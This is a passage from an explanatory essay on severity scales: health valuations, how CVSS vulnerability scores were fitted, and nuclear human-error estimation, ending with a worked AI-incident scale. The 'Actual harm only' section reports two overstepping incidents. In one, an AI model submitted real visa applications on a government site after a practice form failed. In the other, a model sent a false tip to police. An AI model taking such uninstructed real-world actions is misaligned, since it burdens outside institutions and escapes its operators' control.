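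A Hungarian study gives this explanation some support. Pangestu, Roudijk and colleagues (2025), in *Child- versus adult-perspective composite time trade-off valuations*, compared answers that the same people gave for themselves and for a child. The child's values were higher for states better than dead and lower for states worse than dead. After adjustment for respondents' characteristics, perspective no longer predicted the values. Part of the difference was associated with education, region, being a parent, and believing that a child's life is worth more than an adult's.

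Some decision makers would rather use young people's own preferences. Defenders of the protocol reply that adults pay for public health care and vote on it, that children may misunderstand the trade-offs, and that asking them to weigh a child's death is ethically doubtful. These are good reasons not to give ten-year-olds the interview, but they don't show that adults' answers are accurate.

Recent studies compromise by letting adolescents make the pairwise choices, which do not mention death. *Valuing Child Health* (2026) combines the choices of 714 American adolescents and 1,669 adults, but its anchors come from 199 adults. The British study does the same. Adolescents can therefore influence whether pain counts for more than sadness, but not how bad either is compared with death.

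*Comparison of Adult and Adolescent Preferences Toward EQ-5D-Y-3L Health States* (Prevolnik Rupel, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues, 2021) cannot show whether adults and adolescents would have set different anchors. The study surveyed at least 700 adolescents and 1,000 adults in each of Germany, Slovenia and Spain, and compared their choices on a scale that set the best state to 1 and the worst to 0 for both groups. This scale removes any difference in how close to death each group considers the worst state.

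A more radical proposal is to replace separate interviews with group discussion. *Valuing health states for infants and toddlers* reports Hausman's recommendation that groups deliberate about the values, and suggests including parents, experts in child development and other adults. The groups would have to explain their reasons, which might reveal whether they were judging the illness or the death. But the paper warns that values from a new method may not be comparable with existing ones. A child's measured health could then change just because the child had become old enough for the next questionnaire.

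## How expert comparisons set the scores for software vulnerabilities

The health studies turn comparisons into weights by using trade-offs against death, or by borrowing weights based on such trade-offs. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a severity scale in computer security, also uses expert comparisons but has no reference cases of that kind. It scores software flaws from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. Its designers fixed the scores that separate one severity label from the next, and fitted the other scores between those boundaries.

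A US government advisory council commissioned CVSS in 2003, and FIRST, a non-profit association of security response teams, has run it since 2005. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are labeled "low", 4.0 to 6.9 "medium", 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and 9.0 to 10 "critical".

"Severity" has a broader meaning in CVSS than in an incident scale, because some of the inputs describe how easy an attack would be. Under the current specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), a flaw that attackers can reach over a network scores higher than one that requires physical access, because more people could exploit it. The score therefore mixes potential harm with something close to its likelihood. FIRST also excludes much of what a regulator would want to know, including the number of customers affected, the money lost and threats to life or property, although organisations can record a danger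 to human safety when they adapt a score to their own systems.

### An equation fitted to labels

Version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), released in 2015, describes a flaw by eight features. Four concern how easy an attack is: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what access privileges it requires, and whether another person has to do something, such as open a file. Three concern the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last is whether the damage can cross a security boundary into other systems. The values of these features can be combined in 2,592 ways.

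An equation turns each combination into a score. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, reprint the formulas. For damage that stays within the boundary, they are:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

score = impact + exploitability, up to a maximum of 10

C, I and A are each 0.56 for a total loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, 0.22 for some loss and 0 for none. The other four inputs are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85 when the attack is as easy as possible. If anyone on the internet can exploit a flaw unaided and cause a total loss of all three, the score is 5.87 + 3.89, or 9.8 after rounding. This was the most common type of flaw in the US National Vulnerability Database in January 2021, accounting for 9,979 of the 73,446 flaws scored under version 3.1. The equation for damage that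 crosses the boundary has a term raised to the 15th power.

The version 3 specification does not explain where these numbers come from. Mell, Spring and colleagues describe how the equation was developed in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (2022), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The specialists who maintain CVSS took a set of real flaws and labelled each one low, medium-low, medium-high, high or critical. They then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would score each flaw within the right band. CVSS has only four bands above zero, so the mathematicians could treat a medium-low flaw as either low or medium, and a medium-high flaw as either medium or high.

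The mathematicians could not find an equation that scored every labelled flaw within its band, so the specification states an "acceptable deviation" of 0.5 points, the farthest that any of them falls outside it. A "high" flaw that scores 9.3 deviates by 0.4 because its band ends at 8.9, while one that scores 7.1 does not deviate. The labels constrain the scores only loosely, since an equation that gave every "high" flaw 7.0 would have fit the labels as well as one that gave them all 8.9. The specification does not include the labelled flaws, so outsiders cannot repeat the fitting.

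Critics object that the equation does arithmetic on ordered categories without justification. Mell and colleagues agree that such arithmetic is usually invalid, but they argue that the equation can be treated as a black box and judged by its results. They therefore tested whether it ranks flaws as the experts do.

### Sorting instead of comparing every pair

The test used a method from an earlier pilot, which Mell (2021) describes in *The Generation of Software Security Scoring Systems Leveraging Human Expert Opinion*. An expert sees two types of flaw and says whether the first is much less severe, less severe, equally severe, more severe or much more severe. A program uses the answers to insert each new type into a ranked list. If the new type is worse than one already on the list, the next comparison is with a type ranked higher, and the program keeps narrowing the range until it finds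 the right place.

In the NIST test, the experts sorted 66 types of flaw with an average of 216 comparisons, far fewer than the 2,145 needed to compare every pair. They took 3.5 hours on average, or about a minute per comparison.

However, a single wrong answer can put a flaw far from its proper place. Suppose a flaw belongs 50th from the bottom, but the expert mistakenly calls it milder than the one in 33rd place. The program then searches only the lower part of the list, and the flaw ends up just below 33rd place even if every later answer is right. One session cannot reveal such mistakes, because no later answer can contradict an earlier one.

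In the pilot, Mell and two other researchers sorted 65 types of flaw three times each. All three worked in computer security, but none was an experienced vulnerability analyst. A session took 1.4 hours on average. Two sessions by the same person disagreed about an average of 440 of the 2,080 pairs, or 21%, and two sessions by different people disagreed about 622, or 30%. The paper gives these percentages as 10.58% and 14.96%, which would be right if the counts include each pair twice. Either way, people disagreed with themselves about 70% as often as they disagreed with one another. Much of the apparent disagreement between experts may therefore come from each expert's own inconsistency.

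### Constraint graphs and latent scores

The program stores each person's answers as a constraint graph. Each type of flaw is a point, and arrows run from more severe types to less severe ones, with a separate kind of arrow for "much more severe". Types the person called equal form a group.

Another program merges the graphs of several experts by counting their votes on every pair, including votes implied by an expert's ranked list on pairs the expert never compared directly. The program replaces every two opposing votes with one vote for "equal", then picks the answer with the most votes. In the NIST version, a tie between "equal" and "more severe" goes to "more severe". The program adds the results to the merged graph one by one, starting with the pairs on which the experts agreed most. It drops any result that would create a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A.

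A Bradley-Terry model would use the same votes differently. The table shows what each method makes of 12 votes on a pair:

| Votes for A and B as the worse flaw | Merged constraint graph | Bradley-Terry gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | Equal | 0 |
| 7 and 5 | Equal | 0.34 |
| 8 and 4 | A is worse | 0.69 |
| 11 and 1 | A is worse | 2.4 |
| 12 and 0 | A is worse | Infinite |

The constraint graph treats a majority of eight to four like a unanimous vote, so it loses the information that a latent-score model uses to estimate distances. But it handles unanimous votes without trouble and doesn't require the assumption that disagreement measures distance. The only information about distance comes from the word "much", which sets a larger minimum gap. For the pilot, Mell required a gap of at least 0.5 points for "more severe" and 1.5 points for "much more severe", and describes these values as somewhat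 arbitrary. Many sets of scores met the requirements, and the program chose one.

Mell's program also lets users "peg" some flaws to fixed scores, much as a severity scale might use reference cases. But pegs provide less information in a constraint graph than in a latent-score model. For example, if A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and the minimum gap is 0.5, then pegging C at 1 and A at 9 still allows B any score from 1.5 to 8.5. A latent-score model would also use the size of the majorities to place B between A and C, once someone had chosen the curve that relates majorities to score differences.

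### How well the equation did

The 12 experts in the NIST test all helped maintain CVSS, and the 66 types of flaw they sorted covered 90% of the published flaws in the database. One expert entered every answer backwards, and disagreed with the others on 82% of pairs until the researchers noticed and reversed the answers. Another finished in 43 minutes, then repeated the task and gave different answers on 27.9% of pairs. On average, two experts disagreed on 22.5% of pairs, including 14.4% where they ranked the two flaws in opposite orders.

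The merged graph sorted the 66 types into 16 groups, each containing flaws of equal severity. To build it, the program dropped 130 of the 2,145 results because they contradicted stronger ones. Mell and colleagues then searched for scores that satisfied the graph and were as close as possible to the existing CVSS scores. One set minimised the average difference from CVSS, at 0.13 points, and another minimised the maximum difference, at 0.40. Using a single set for both gave similar results, with an average of 0.17 and a maximum of 0.40. The maximum depends somewhat on who took part, and averaged 0.52 when the researchers left out one expert at a time.

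Only one type of flaw was in the wrong severity band. To exploit it, an attacker needs administrator privileges and access to the local network. Its CVSS score is 6.8 ("medium"), but the closest score consistent with the graph was 7.2 ("high").

This is good evidence that the equation ranks common flaws much as the maintainers do, but weaker evidence that the ranking is right. Although the researchers told the experts to ignore existing CVSS scores, people who have worked with those scores for years may have absorbed them. The test also covers only 66 combinations, and nobody has formally checked the equation on the other 2,430 that score above zero.

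The test barely checks whether the distances between scores are right. Squaring every score and dividing by ten would change 9.8 to 9.6, 7.0 to 4.9 and 4.0 to 1.6, but the order would stay the same. The new scores would therefore also be close to a set that satisfied the graph, provided the gaps marked "much" stayed large enough. Mell and colleagues accept this limit and consider the equation's arithmetic acceptable only if people use the scores to rank flaws.

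### From 15 million combinations to 101 scores

Mell planned to help create version 4.0 with the same approach, but FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes a method based on latent scores instead. The National Vulnerability Database now supports version 4.0, according to its *CVSS v4.0 Official Support*.

Version 4.0 has about 15 million combinations of features, far too many for volunteers to compare, so the designers grouped the features and gave each group a few levels. The attacker's access, damage to other systems, and whether attackers are known to have used the flaw each have three levels. The difficulty of the attack has two, and damage to the vulnerable system, combined with how much the organisation depends on it, has five. Multiplying these numbers gives 270 sets of flaws. The designers made this grouping before the comparisons began,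 so the experts' answers cannot show whether the flaws within a set are about equally severe.

Experts then compared flaws that represented the different sets. FIRST turned their answers into a ranking with Elo, the system used to rate chess players. Each time an expert calls one set worse than another, the program moves points from the milder set to the worse one, and moves more points if the answer was unexpected. With the usual chess formula, the chance that an expert calls set i worse than set j depends on their points, p:

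P(i judged worse than j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(p_i − p_j)/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to a 64% majority. The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, with about 174 points to one unit of log-odds, so Elo points are latent scores.

Unanimous votes also cause their usual problem here. If experts always call a set worse than its rivals, each further comparison adds a few more points to its lead, so the final lead depends on how many comparisons the experts make and how many points move each time. FIRST acknowledges that such settings matter, but reports that they tended to converge on similar values during development, and considers the ranking stable.

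FIRST then connected the ranking to the old severity labels. Five of the more than 30 members of the group that maintains CVSS each marked where "low" should become "medium", "medium" should become "high" and "high" should become "critical". FIRST used the averages of their marks as the boundaries. This kept the labels roughly compatible with version 3, but which flaws count as critical depends on the opinions of five people.

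FIRST then had to fit the sets in each band into the scores available there. The "low" band has 39 scores, "medium" has 30, "high" has 20 and "critical" has only 11. A clustering program gave the same score to sets with similar numbers of Elo points. Suppose a band has three available scores and five sets, with 1,500, 1,510, 1,600, 1,900 and 1,905 points. The program would group the first two sets and the last two, leaving the third on its own. If each group gets one of the three scores, a lead of about 95 points and a lead of about 300 points both become a difference of 0.1 in score.

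Finally, FIRST adjusted the scores within each set so that, where possible, any change in a flaw's description would change its score. The worst flaw in a set keeps the set's score, and milder ones score slightly lower, depending on how many steps below the worst they are. Steps within a group of features count equally, so lowering the damage to confidentiality from "high" to "low" counts as much as lowering it from "low" to "none". FIRST intended these adjustments to be no larger than the experts' uncertainty about the order of the sets.

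### Boundaries are not reference weights

The resulting order has a good basis because it combines the judgments of several experts, each of whom only had to say which flaw was worse. But the scores do not measure how much worse one flaw is than another. A flaw that scores 10 is not twice as bad as one that scores 5, and the procedure was not designed to make it so. Adding up CVSS scores can therefore mislead, just as adding up severity levels does.

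The boundaries at 4, 7 and 9 anchor only the labels. FIRST could have put them at 10, 100 and 1,000 without contradicting any of the experts' comparisons, but it kept the old range because people were used to it. The legal thresholds for reporting AI incidents have the same limitation, since they fix where a category begins but not how much worse the incidents above the threshold are.

Elo points would be a better basis for severity weights than the final scores, because they keep the distances that the clustering removes. FIRST would need harm measurements for several types of flaw, and could then fit a curve through them as the health researchers did. Mell considered tying flaws to expected financial losses or to the probability of an intrusion, but concluded that such data are generally unavailable. Boundaries are much easier to set, since five people can mark them on a ranked list, and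 they are enough when an organisation only needs to know which flaws to treat as critical.

### Why scoring systems disagree

Several other systems now compete with CVSS or supplement it. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, compared four of them on 600 flaws in Microsoft products, disclosed between April and July 2024. Besides CVSS, they tested:

- the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days
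- the Exploitability Index, which predicts exploitation from the description of a flaw and the history of the product
- Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which recommends how urgently to act

Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four systems. Cohen's kappa was between −0.01 and 0.03 for every pair of systems, which is about the agreement expected by chance. These values exaggerate the disagreement because Koscinski and colleagues divided most of the scales into ten equal bins to calculate kappa, and nearly all EPSS scores fall in the lowest bin. Two systems could rank every flaw in the same order and still have a kappa near 0 if all of one system's scores fell in a single bin. Rank correlations, which avoid this problem, were weak to moderate between CVSS and the two systems that predict exploitation.

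EPSS and the Exploitability Index estimate how likely an attack is, while CVSS is meant to measure severity. Attackers may have little interest in a severe flaw, so disagreement between these scores does not show that CVSS measures severity badly.

The comparison also shows that CVSS produces too many ties. It gave 198 flaws the same score, at a rank within its top 20, which gives little help to an organisation that can fix 20 flaws this week. The scale has 101 possible scores, but many flaws tie because real flaws cluster in a few common combinations of features.

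Hellsten and colleagues, several of whom work for Lockheed Martin, compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and Lockheed Martin's threat score, IronMiner, on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power grid network that attackers struck in 2015. They again found that the systems disagreed substantially, and suggest that the choice of system could change which flaws an operator fixes first. They propose combining the systems, for example in a weighted composite score. But a composite requires deciding how many percentage points of risk equal one CVSS point, and CVSS provides no basis for that decision. Multiplying a CVSS score by an EPSS probability would repeat the mistake of multiplying the levels of a risk matrix.

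People also disagree when they use CVSS itself. Hellsten and colleagues cite a survey of 196 professional users by Wunder and colleagues, in which ratings of the same flaw differed between people and changed over time. The main cause was ambiguous definitions, including that of "scope", which records whether damage crosses a security boundary. Version 4.0 replaced scope with separate ratings for the vulnerable system and for other systems. The NIST test could not detect such errors because its experts compared flaws whose features were already filled in. Developers of a severity scale for AI incidents would also need to test whether people describe the same incident in the same way before testing whether they rank the descriptions alike.

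### Decisions in place of scores

SSVC avoids numbers altogether. In the version from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, an analyst answers four questions:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or has anyone published a way to do so?
- Would an attacker gain partial or total control?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- How much would it affect the organisation's mission and the public's well-being?

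The answers lead to one of four recommendations. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, "Track*" means watching it more closely, "Attend" means fixing it sooner than usual, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible.

*CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC*, from CERT/CC, a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, applies the same idea to CVSS. Its tables convert the levels of the feature groups directly into labels from "low" to "critical", without calculating a score. CERT/CC argues that people often misuse the scores and so set poor priorities, and that the tables prove the scores unnecessary. The tables should usually give the same label as the official calculator, but they may differ for some flaws near a boundary, because FIRST's final adjustment could lower a score from 7.0 to 6.9.

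This argument is strong where people use only the label. FIRST chose the boundaries to preserve the labels, so an organisation that converts a score back into a label gains nothing from the intermediate number. A recommendation such as "Attend" is also harder to average or multiply by mistake than a score such as 7.3.

Categories still depend on where someone sets the boundaries. Koscinski and colleagues did not know how much each flaw would affect a particular organisation, so they applied SSVC three times, assuming a low, medium or high effect. With a medium effect, the top three categories contained 8, 13 and 37 flaws. With a high effect, they contained more than half of the 600 flaws, too many to help set priorities.

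For AI incidents, categories would suit decisions such as whether to investigate or alert other countries, and the escalation flowchart by Gomez and colleagues already uses them this way. But a regulator could not use categories to determine whether a quarter with one "Act" incident was worse than a quarter with 40 "Attend" incidents.

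## Estimating human error from tasks with known error rates

Mell could not tie vulnerability scores to real losses because the data were missing. Nuclear safety analysts in the early 1980s similarly lacked data on human error. Operators' mistakes had contributed to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted risk assessments to include the chance that an operator would get a task wrong. Observing enough errors in real plants would have taken too long and cost too much. The analysts instead proposed asking experts which of two tasks was more prone to error, and including some tasks with known error rates.

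The results are probabilities, not severity weights. Operators may make a harmless error 1,000 times as often as one that damages the reactor. The case matters for severity scales because its reference values can, at least in principle, be measured by counting errors, whereas counting events can't show how much worse a privacy breach is than a broken leg.

### From votes to probabilities

Seaver and Stillwell (1983), in *Procedures for Using Expert Judgment to Estimate Human Error Probabilities*, set out the method for the NRC. D. M. Hunns and B. K. Daniels had already used it to estimate the probability of a train disaster. Each expert sees two tasks at a time and picks the one where an error is more likely, with no option to call them equal. The analyst turns the votes into latent scores with Thurstone's model, then converts the scores into probabilities:

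log₁₀(error probability) = a × s + b

Here s is a task's latent score, and each extra unit multiplies the probability by 10^a. Two tasks with known probabilities give two equations, which are enough to find a and b.

One argument for the method is that people are better at comparing probabilities than at estimating them. Seaver and Stillwell cite a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, in which people could generally tell which of two events was more likely if one was at least twice as likely as the other, but were not very good at estimating the ratio.

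The worked example in the procedure uses invented votes from 20 judges on six situations in which a maintenance worker might fail to check a valve. Suppose the error probability is 0.0004 in the situation with the lowest latent score, −0.64, and 0.01 in the one with the highest, 0.84. Then:

a = (log₁₀ 0.01 − log₁₀ 0.0004) / (0.84 + 0.64) = 0.945

b = −2 − 0.945 × 0.84 = −2.79

The third column of the table gives the resulting probabilities for four of the situations. The last column shows what happens if the true probability for the riskiest situation is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

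| Situation | Latent score | Probability | If the top value is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short checklist, worker's own safety at stake | −0.64 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Short checklist, own safety not at stake | 0.06 | 0.0018 | 0.0054 |
| Long list without ticking off items | 0.38 | 0.0037 | 0.018 |
| No list | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

### How an error in one known rate spreads

The two middle estimates rise by factors of 3.0 and 4.9, although no vote has changed. The reason is easier to see if the formula is written in terms of the two reference tasks, with scores s₁ and s₂ and probabilities p₁ and p₂:

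p = p₁^(1−t) × p₂^t, where t = (s − s₁) / (s₂ − s₁)

The number t gives a task's position on the scale, from 0 at the first reference task to 1 at the second. If p₂ is ten times too low, the estimate for a task at t is wrong by a factor of 10^t. The estimate is about three times too low for a task halfway between the reference tasks, and about 32 times too low for a task at t = 1.5, beyond the second. For a task at t = −0.5, beyond the first, it is about three times too high. If both reference values are ten times too low, every estimate is ten times too low, but the ratios between tasks are still right.

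Reference tasks should therefore lie near the ends of the scale, so that the analyst rarely has to extend the line beyond them. Using more than two also helps, because a single bad value has less influence on a line fitted to all of them. A flexible curve such as loess would need far more reference tasks than the analysts had.

The known rates were also uncertain. Many came from Swain and Guttmann's handbook of human reliability, and Seaver and Stillwell say its figures generally rest on extrapolation from partly related data or on the handbook writers' own judgment. Where no known rates exist, Seaver and Stillwell suggest asking the experts to estimate a couple of probabilities directly, but the reference tasks then depend on the kind of numerical judgment the method was meant to avoid.

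This procedure also needs a special rule for unanimous votes. It treats a unanimous vote by ten experts as a gap of 1.69, about the same as a 95% majority. Seaver and Stillwell warn against pairing two versions of a task that differ only in the operator's stress. Every expert might call the stressful version riskier, and the method would then produce a large gap even if stress hardly changed the probability of error.

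### The 1984 test

*Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment* (Comer, Seaver and colleagues, 1984) compared the method with direct estimation. Nineteen certified instructors for boiling water reactors, with an average of 11 years' experience, judged 15 tasks involving whole plant systems and 20 smaller tasks involving particular components and controls.

Each instructor compared every pair of tasks within each set, 295 pairs in all, and then directly estimated the error probability of every task. The comparisons came first because people would find it hard to remember so many choices and make their numerical estimates match them.

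Individual instructors were quite consistent. The test counts sets of three tasks whose comparisons form a cycle (A above B, B above C, but C above A). The 15 system tasks give 455 possible sets of three, and the average instructor gave circular answers for about 16 of them, compared with about 114 expected from guessing.

The instructors agreed less well with one another. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), their agreement was 0.54 and 0.57 on the two sets of pairwise comparisons, and 0.39 and 0.42 on the direct estimates. The average rank correlation between two instructors was therefore a little over 0.5 for the pairs and a little under 0.4 for the direct estimates. Agreement may have been higher on the pairs even if comparing tasks is no easier, because each instructor compared a task 14 or 19 times, which averages out some careless answers, but estimated it directly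 only once.

The two methods produced similar results. The logarithms of their estimates correlated at 0.94 for the system tasks and 0.89 for the component tasks. With four reference tasks, the two estimates differed by a factor of ten or more for only one of the 15 system tasks. However, some of this agreement comes from the study's design, because the same people supplied both sets of judgments and the reference values for the system tasks were the instructors' own direct estimates.

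Agreement with the handbook, which covered the component tasks, was weaker. The handbook's figures correlated at 0.68 with the direct estimates and 0.57 with the pairwise estimates (another passage of the study gives 0.40 for the pairwise estimates). These correlations do not show which source was more accurate, and Comer and colleagues note that nobody had the actual error rates needed to find out.

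### Same votes, different reference tasks

For the component tasks, the study tried reference values from the instructors' direct estimates, the handbook, and experiments in a control room simulator. It used either two or four reference tasks from each source. The table shows the estimates for the tasks with the lowest and highest latent scores, and the ratio between them, calculated before rounding.

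| Reference values | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two direct estimates | 0.000002 | 0.04 | 24,000 |
| Four direct estimates | 0.000006 | 0.06 | 10,000 |
| Two handbook values | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 2,500 |
| Four handbook values | 0.00006 | 0.04 | 620 |
| Two simulator values | 0.0002 | 0.03 | 150 |
| Four simulator values | 0.0008 | 0.005 | 7 |

The instructors' votes are the same in every row, but depending on the reference tasks, an error on the riskiest task is 7 or 24,000 times as likely as one on the safest. The ranking never changes, and the correlation between the logarithms of any two rows would be 1.

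Part of the problem came from the lowest-scoring task, which served as a reference task for the direct estimates and the handbook values. Its direct estimate was extremely low, and instructors' paired comparisons and direct estimates conflicted most on this task. Those who ranked it as relatively risky in the paired comparisons tended to rank it as relatively safe in their direct estimates.

Simulator data existed for only four of the tasks, which covered about half the range of latent scores, so the line had to extend well beyond them at both ends. But the simulator values are the only reference values in the test that came from watching people work, so they are the closest thing to a check on the experts.

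The instructors' judgments matched the simulator error rates poorly. The published values of a and b imply simulator rates of about 0.007, 0.0006, 0.0005 and 0.006 for tasks 1 to 4. Operators in the simulator made errors about nine times as often on task 4 as on task 2, yet 17 of the 19 instructors thought an error was more likely on task 2. Across the four tasks, the line explains only about a tenth of the variance in the logarithms of the simulator rates. Four tasks are too few to discredit the method, and the simulator rates contain errors too, but the result is a warning that experts can agree strongly on an order that measurement does not support.

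Comer and colleagues conclude that analysts should use more than two reference tasks, preferably about four. This is sensible, though the table suggests that even with four tasks, the source of the values still matters a great deal.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The study reports statistical confidence limits, which show how much an estimate might change with a different but similar group of experts. For the component tasks, the upper limit was 3 to 43 times the lower limit with direct estimation, and 25 to 333 times with pairwise comparisons and four directly estimated reference tasks. Most of the extra width came from uncertainty about a and b rather than about the latent scores, so adding more votes would not have narrowed the limits much.

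The instructors also gave their own upper and lower bounds for each error probability, to allow for differences in factors such as training, fatigue and plant layout. For the system tasks, the combined upper bound was 30 to 333 times the lower one. For the component tasks, the bounds were generally somewhat wider than the handbook's. A severity scale would also need to separate these two kinds of uncertainty, especially for broad descriptions such as "a privacy breach".

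The instructors needed about half an hour to directly estimate probabilities and bounds for all 35 tasks. In the same time, they could make only about 100 pairwise comparisons, enough for 15 tasks. Comer and colleagues advise using at least 10 to 12 experts for pairwise comparisons but accept as few as six for direct estimation. They found only minor differences in quality between the methods and on balance preferred direct estimation, although the instructors thought their pairwise judgments were somewhat more accurate.

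Expert judgment remained part of the field. For ATHEANA, a later method of analysing human error, the NRC developed a process in which experts estimate the probability of unsafe actions in particular circumstances. The NRC later ran a small exercise that asked experts about estimating the time operators need to respond to an event and the time they have, which also affect the probability of error.

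### Why a straight line on a logarithmic scale

The conversion formula assumes that equal steps in latent score multiply the error probability by the same factor. Seaver and Stillwell trace this assumption to Hunns and Daniels and to a 1966 paper by Pontecorvo. They call the conversion a "particularly weak link" and say it has little empirical support. They mention a power law as an alternative, but nobody had studied it for this purpose.

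In unpublished work, they estimated the probability of various causes of death from pairwise comparisons, and the estimates correlated at 0.75 with the actual frequencies. This suggests the votes contained information about the probabilities, but a correlation of this size is weak evidence about the shape of the curve.

The 1984 test found the logarithmic formula more appropriate than a straight line on ordinary probabilities. For the 15 system tasks, the latent scores correlate at 0.94 with the logarithms of the direct estimates and, by a calculation from the published figures, at about 0.88 with the estimates themselves. That difference is modest, and a better reason to reject the straight line is that a line fitted to these tasks gives five of them a negative probability.

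Fitting better than such a poor alternative is weak evidence for the logarithm. The comparison was also mostly between two sets of expert judgments, so it could show that the instructors' numerical estimates rose roughly exponentially with their latent scores, but not that real error rates do. A proper test would need measured error rates for many tasks across the whole scale.

The formula also fails for very likely errors, because it can give a probability above 1. With the two handbook values as reference points, the line reaches 1 at a latent score of 1.46, not far above the riskiest task's score of 1.02. The logit used for disability weights would prevent this. The two formulas are nearly the same for probabilities below about 0.1, so switching would hardly change the estimates for most of the tasks in the test.

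## A worked example for AI incidents

The regulator from the opening example could combine the methods from all these fields in a small severity scale. The scale below is an illustration, not an existing standard. Some of the incidents are real, but every vote and score is invented.

### Writing the scenario cards

Judges see two scenario cards at a time, each with a short description of an incident, and say which was worse. The experiment with coffee and illegal drugs suggests that people judge the same harm differently when they disapprove of its cause. A card should therefore describe the harm and leave out anything that invites blame.

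In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, at 39 mph. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the operator's distraction by a phone as the probable cause. It lists Uber's inadequate safety culture and the pedestrian's own impairment among the contributing factors. These findings matter for preventing another crash, but a severity comparison should leave them out because they don't change how bad the death was.

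Robodebt was an automated Australian programme that chased welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019 for debts they did not owe. The calculation was simple income averaging, so not everyone would call it AI. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. If a card described the whole programme, nearly every judge would call it the worst incident in the set, and unanimous votes don't measure how much worse one incident is than another. The regulator therefore describes one person with an average debt of about A$4,070.

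The full set has eight cards:

| Card | What the judges read |
|---|---|
| False debt | A government program wrongly told a welfare recipient that they owed A$4,070, and debt collectors pursued them. The government cancelled the debt years later. |
| Crushed hand | A warehouse robot crushed a worker's hand, which healed after nine months. |
| Fake pictures | Someone used an image generator to make fake nude pictures of a teacher. |
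| Pension loss | A trading program lost $30 million from a pension fund with 60,000 members. |
| Hearing loss | An accident with an automated machine left a 38-year-old worker completely deaf for life. |
| Leaked records | A chatbot exposed the medical records of 40,000 patients. |
| Fatal collision | A car that was driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian. |
| Eye surgery | A planning program's error left 800 patients with moderately blurred distance vision for life. |

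Every card except the one for the false debt covers everyone the incident harmed. This causes problems later, although it seems natural for a regulator who wants to weigh incidents.

### Actual harm only

Two incidents from 2026 are missing from the table. One of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, and the department processed none of them. In July, another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip never reached police, who later found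 it marked as spam.

If judges rate actual harm, both incidents lose almost every comparison, so the model cannot give them a useful score. If judges rate potential harm, they have to imagine it themselves. One might picture a detective wasting an afternoon on the false tip, while another pictures the arrest of an innocent person. Their disagreement would reflect what they imagined, but the model would treat it as information about severity.

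The regulator therefore asks only about harm that happened and gives both incidents a weight of zero, ignoring the staff time they took up. It still records them separately as control failures. Hoefer describes similar new US guidance, which defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not this affects anyone outside the developer. To include potential harm, the regulator could write a card for a specific outcome, such as a week of detective work on a false lead, and multiply its weight by the probability of that outcome.

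### Choosing the reference cases

The regulator uses one lost year of healthy life, or one DALY, as the unit. The weights of three cards then follow from published disability weights and the durations on the cards:

- Crushed hand: a disability weight of 0.132 for nine months is 0.099, or about 0.1.
- Hearing loss: 0.215 for the worker's remaining 46 years is 9.9, or about 10.
- Eye surgery: 0.031 for an average of 40 years, times 800 patients, is 992, or about 1,000.

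The first two are the reference cases for the conversion. The regulator holds back the weight of the third to test the result.

These weights cover only health, but a judge may also consider the deaf worker's lost career. The reference weights could therefore be too low, though their ratios would still be right if all the weights were too low by the same factor.

For financial harm, the regulator could use an official value for preventing a death, which governments use to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Suppose this value is $10 million. A person who dies at 40 loses 44 years of healthy life, so one unit is worth about $227,000 and the pension fund's loss comes to about 132 units. Such values usually come from what people will pay to reduce small risks, so applying them to money lost from a pension is questionable. The regulator keeps the 132 as a rough check.

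Compensation is an unreliable source of weights because it depends on much more than harm. Robodebt's victims received about A$112 million under a first settlement in 2022. In June 2026 a court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, bringing the total to more than five times the original amount. The victims had appealed after a royal commission (a public inquiry) exposed failings by officials, so the increase probably reflects the government's conduct more than any change in the harm.

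No measurement exists for the fake pictures, so it seems better to use the votes to place that card, with measured cases as references. If a panel assigned the card a weight of, say, 5, the scale would repeat the panel's opinion about the kind of harm that the regulator most needs help with.

### Linking the cards

Eight cards make 28 pairs, so each of 100 judges can compare every pair, for a total of 2,800 votes. At the nuclear instructors' pace, each judge would finish in less than ten minutes, plus some time to read the cards.

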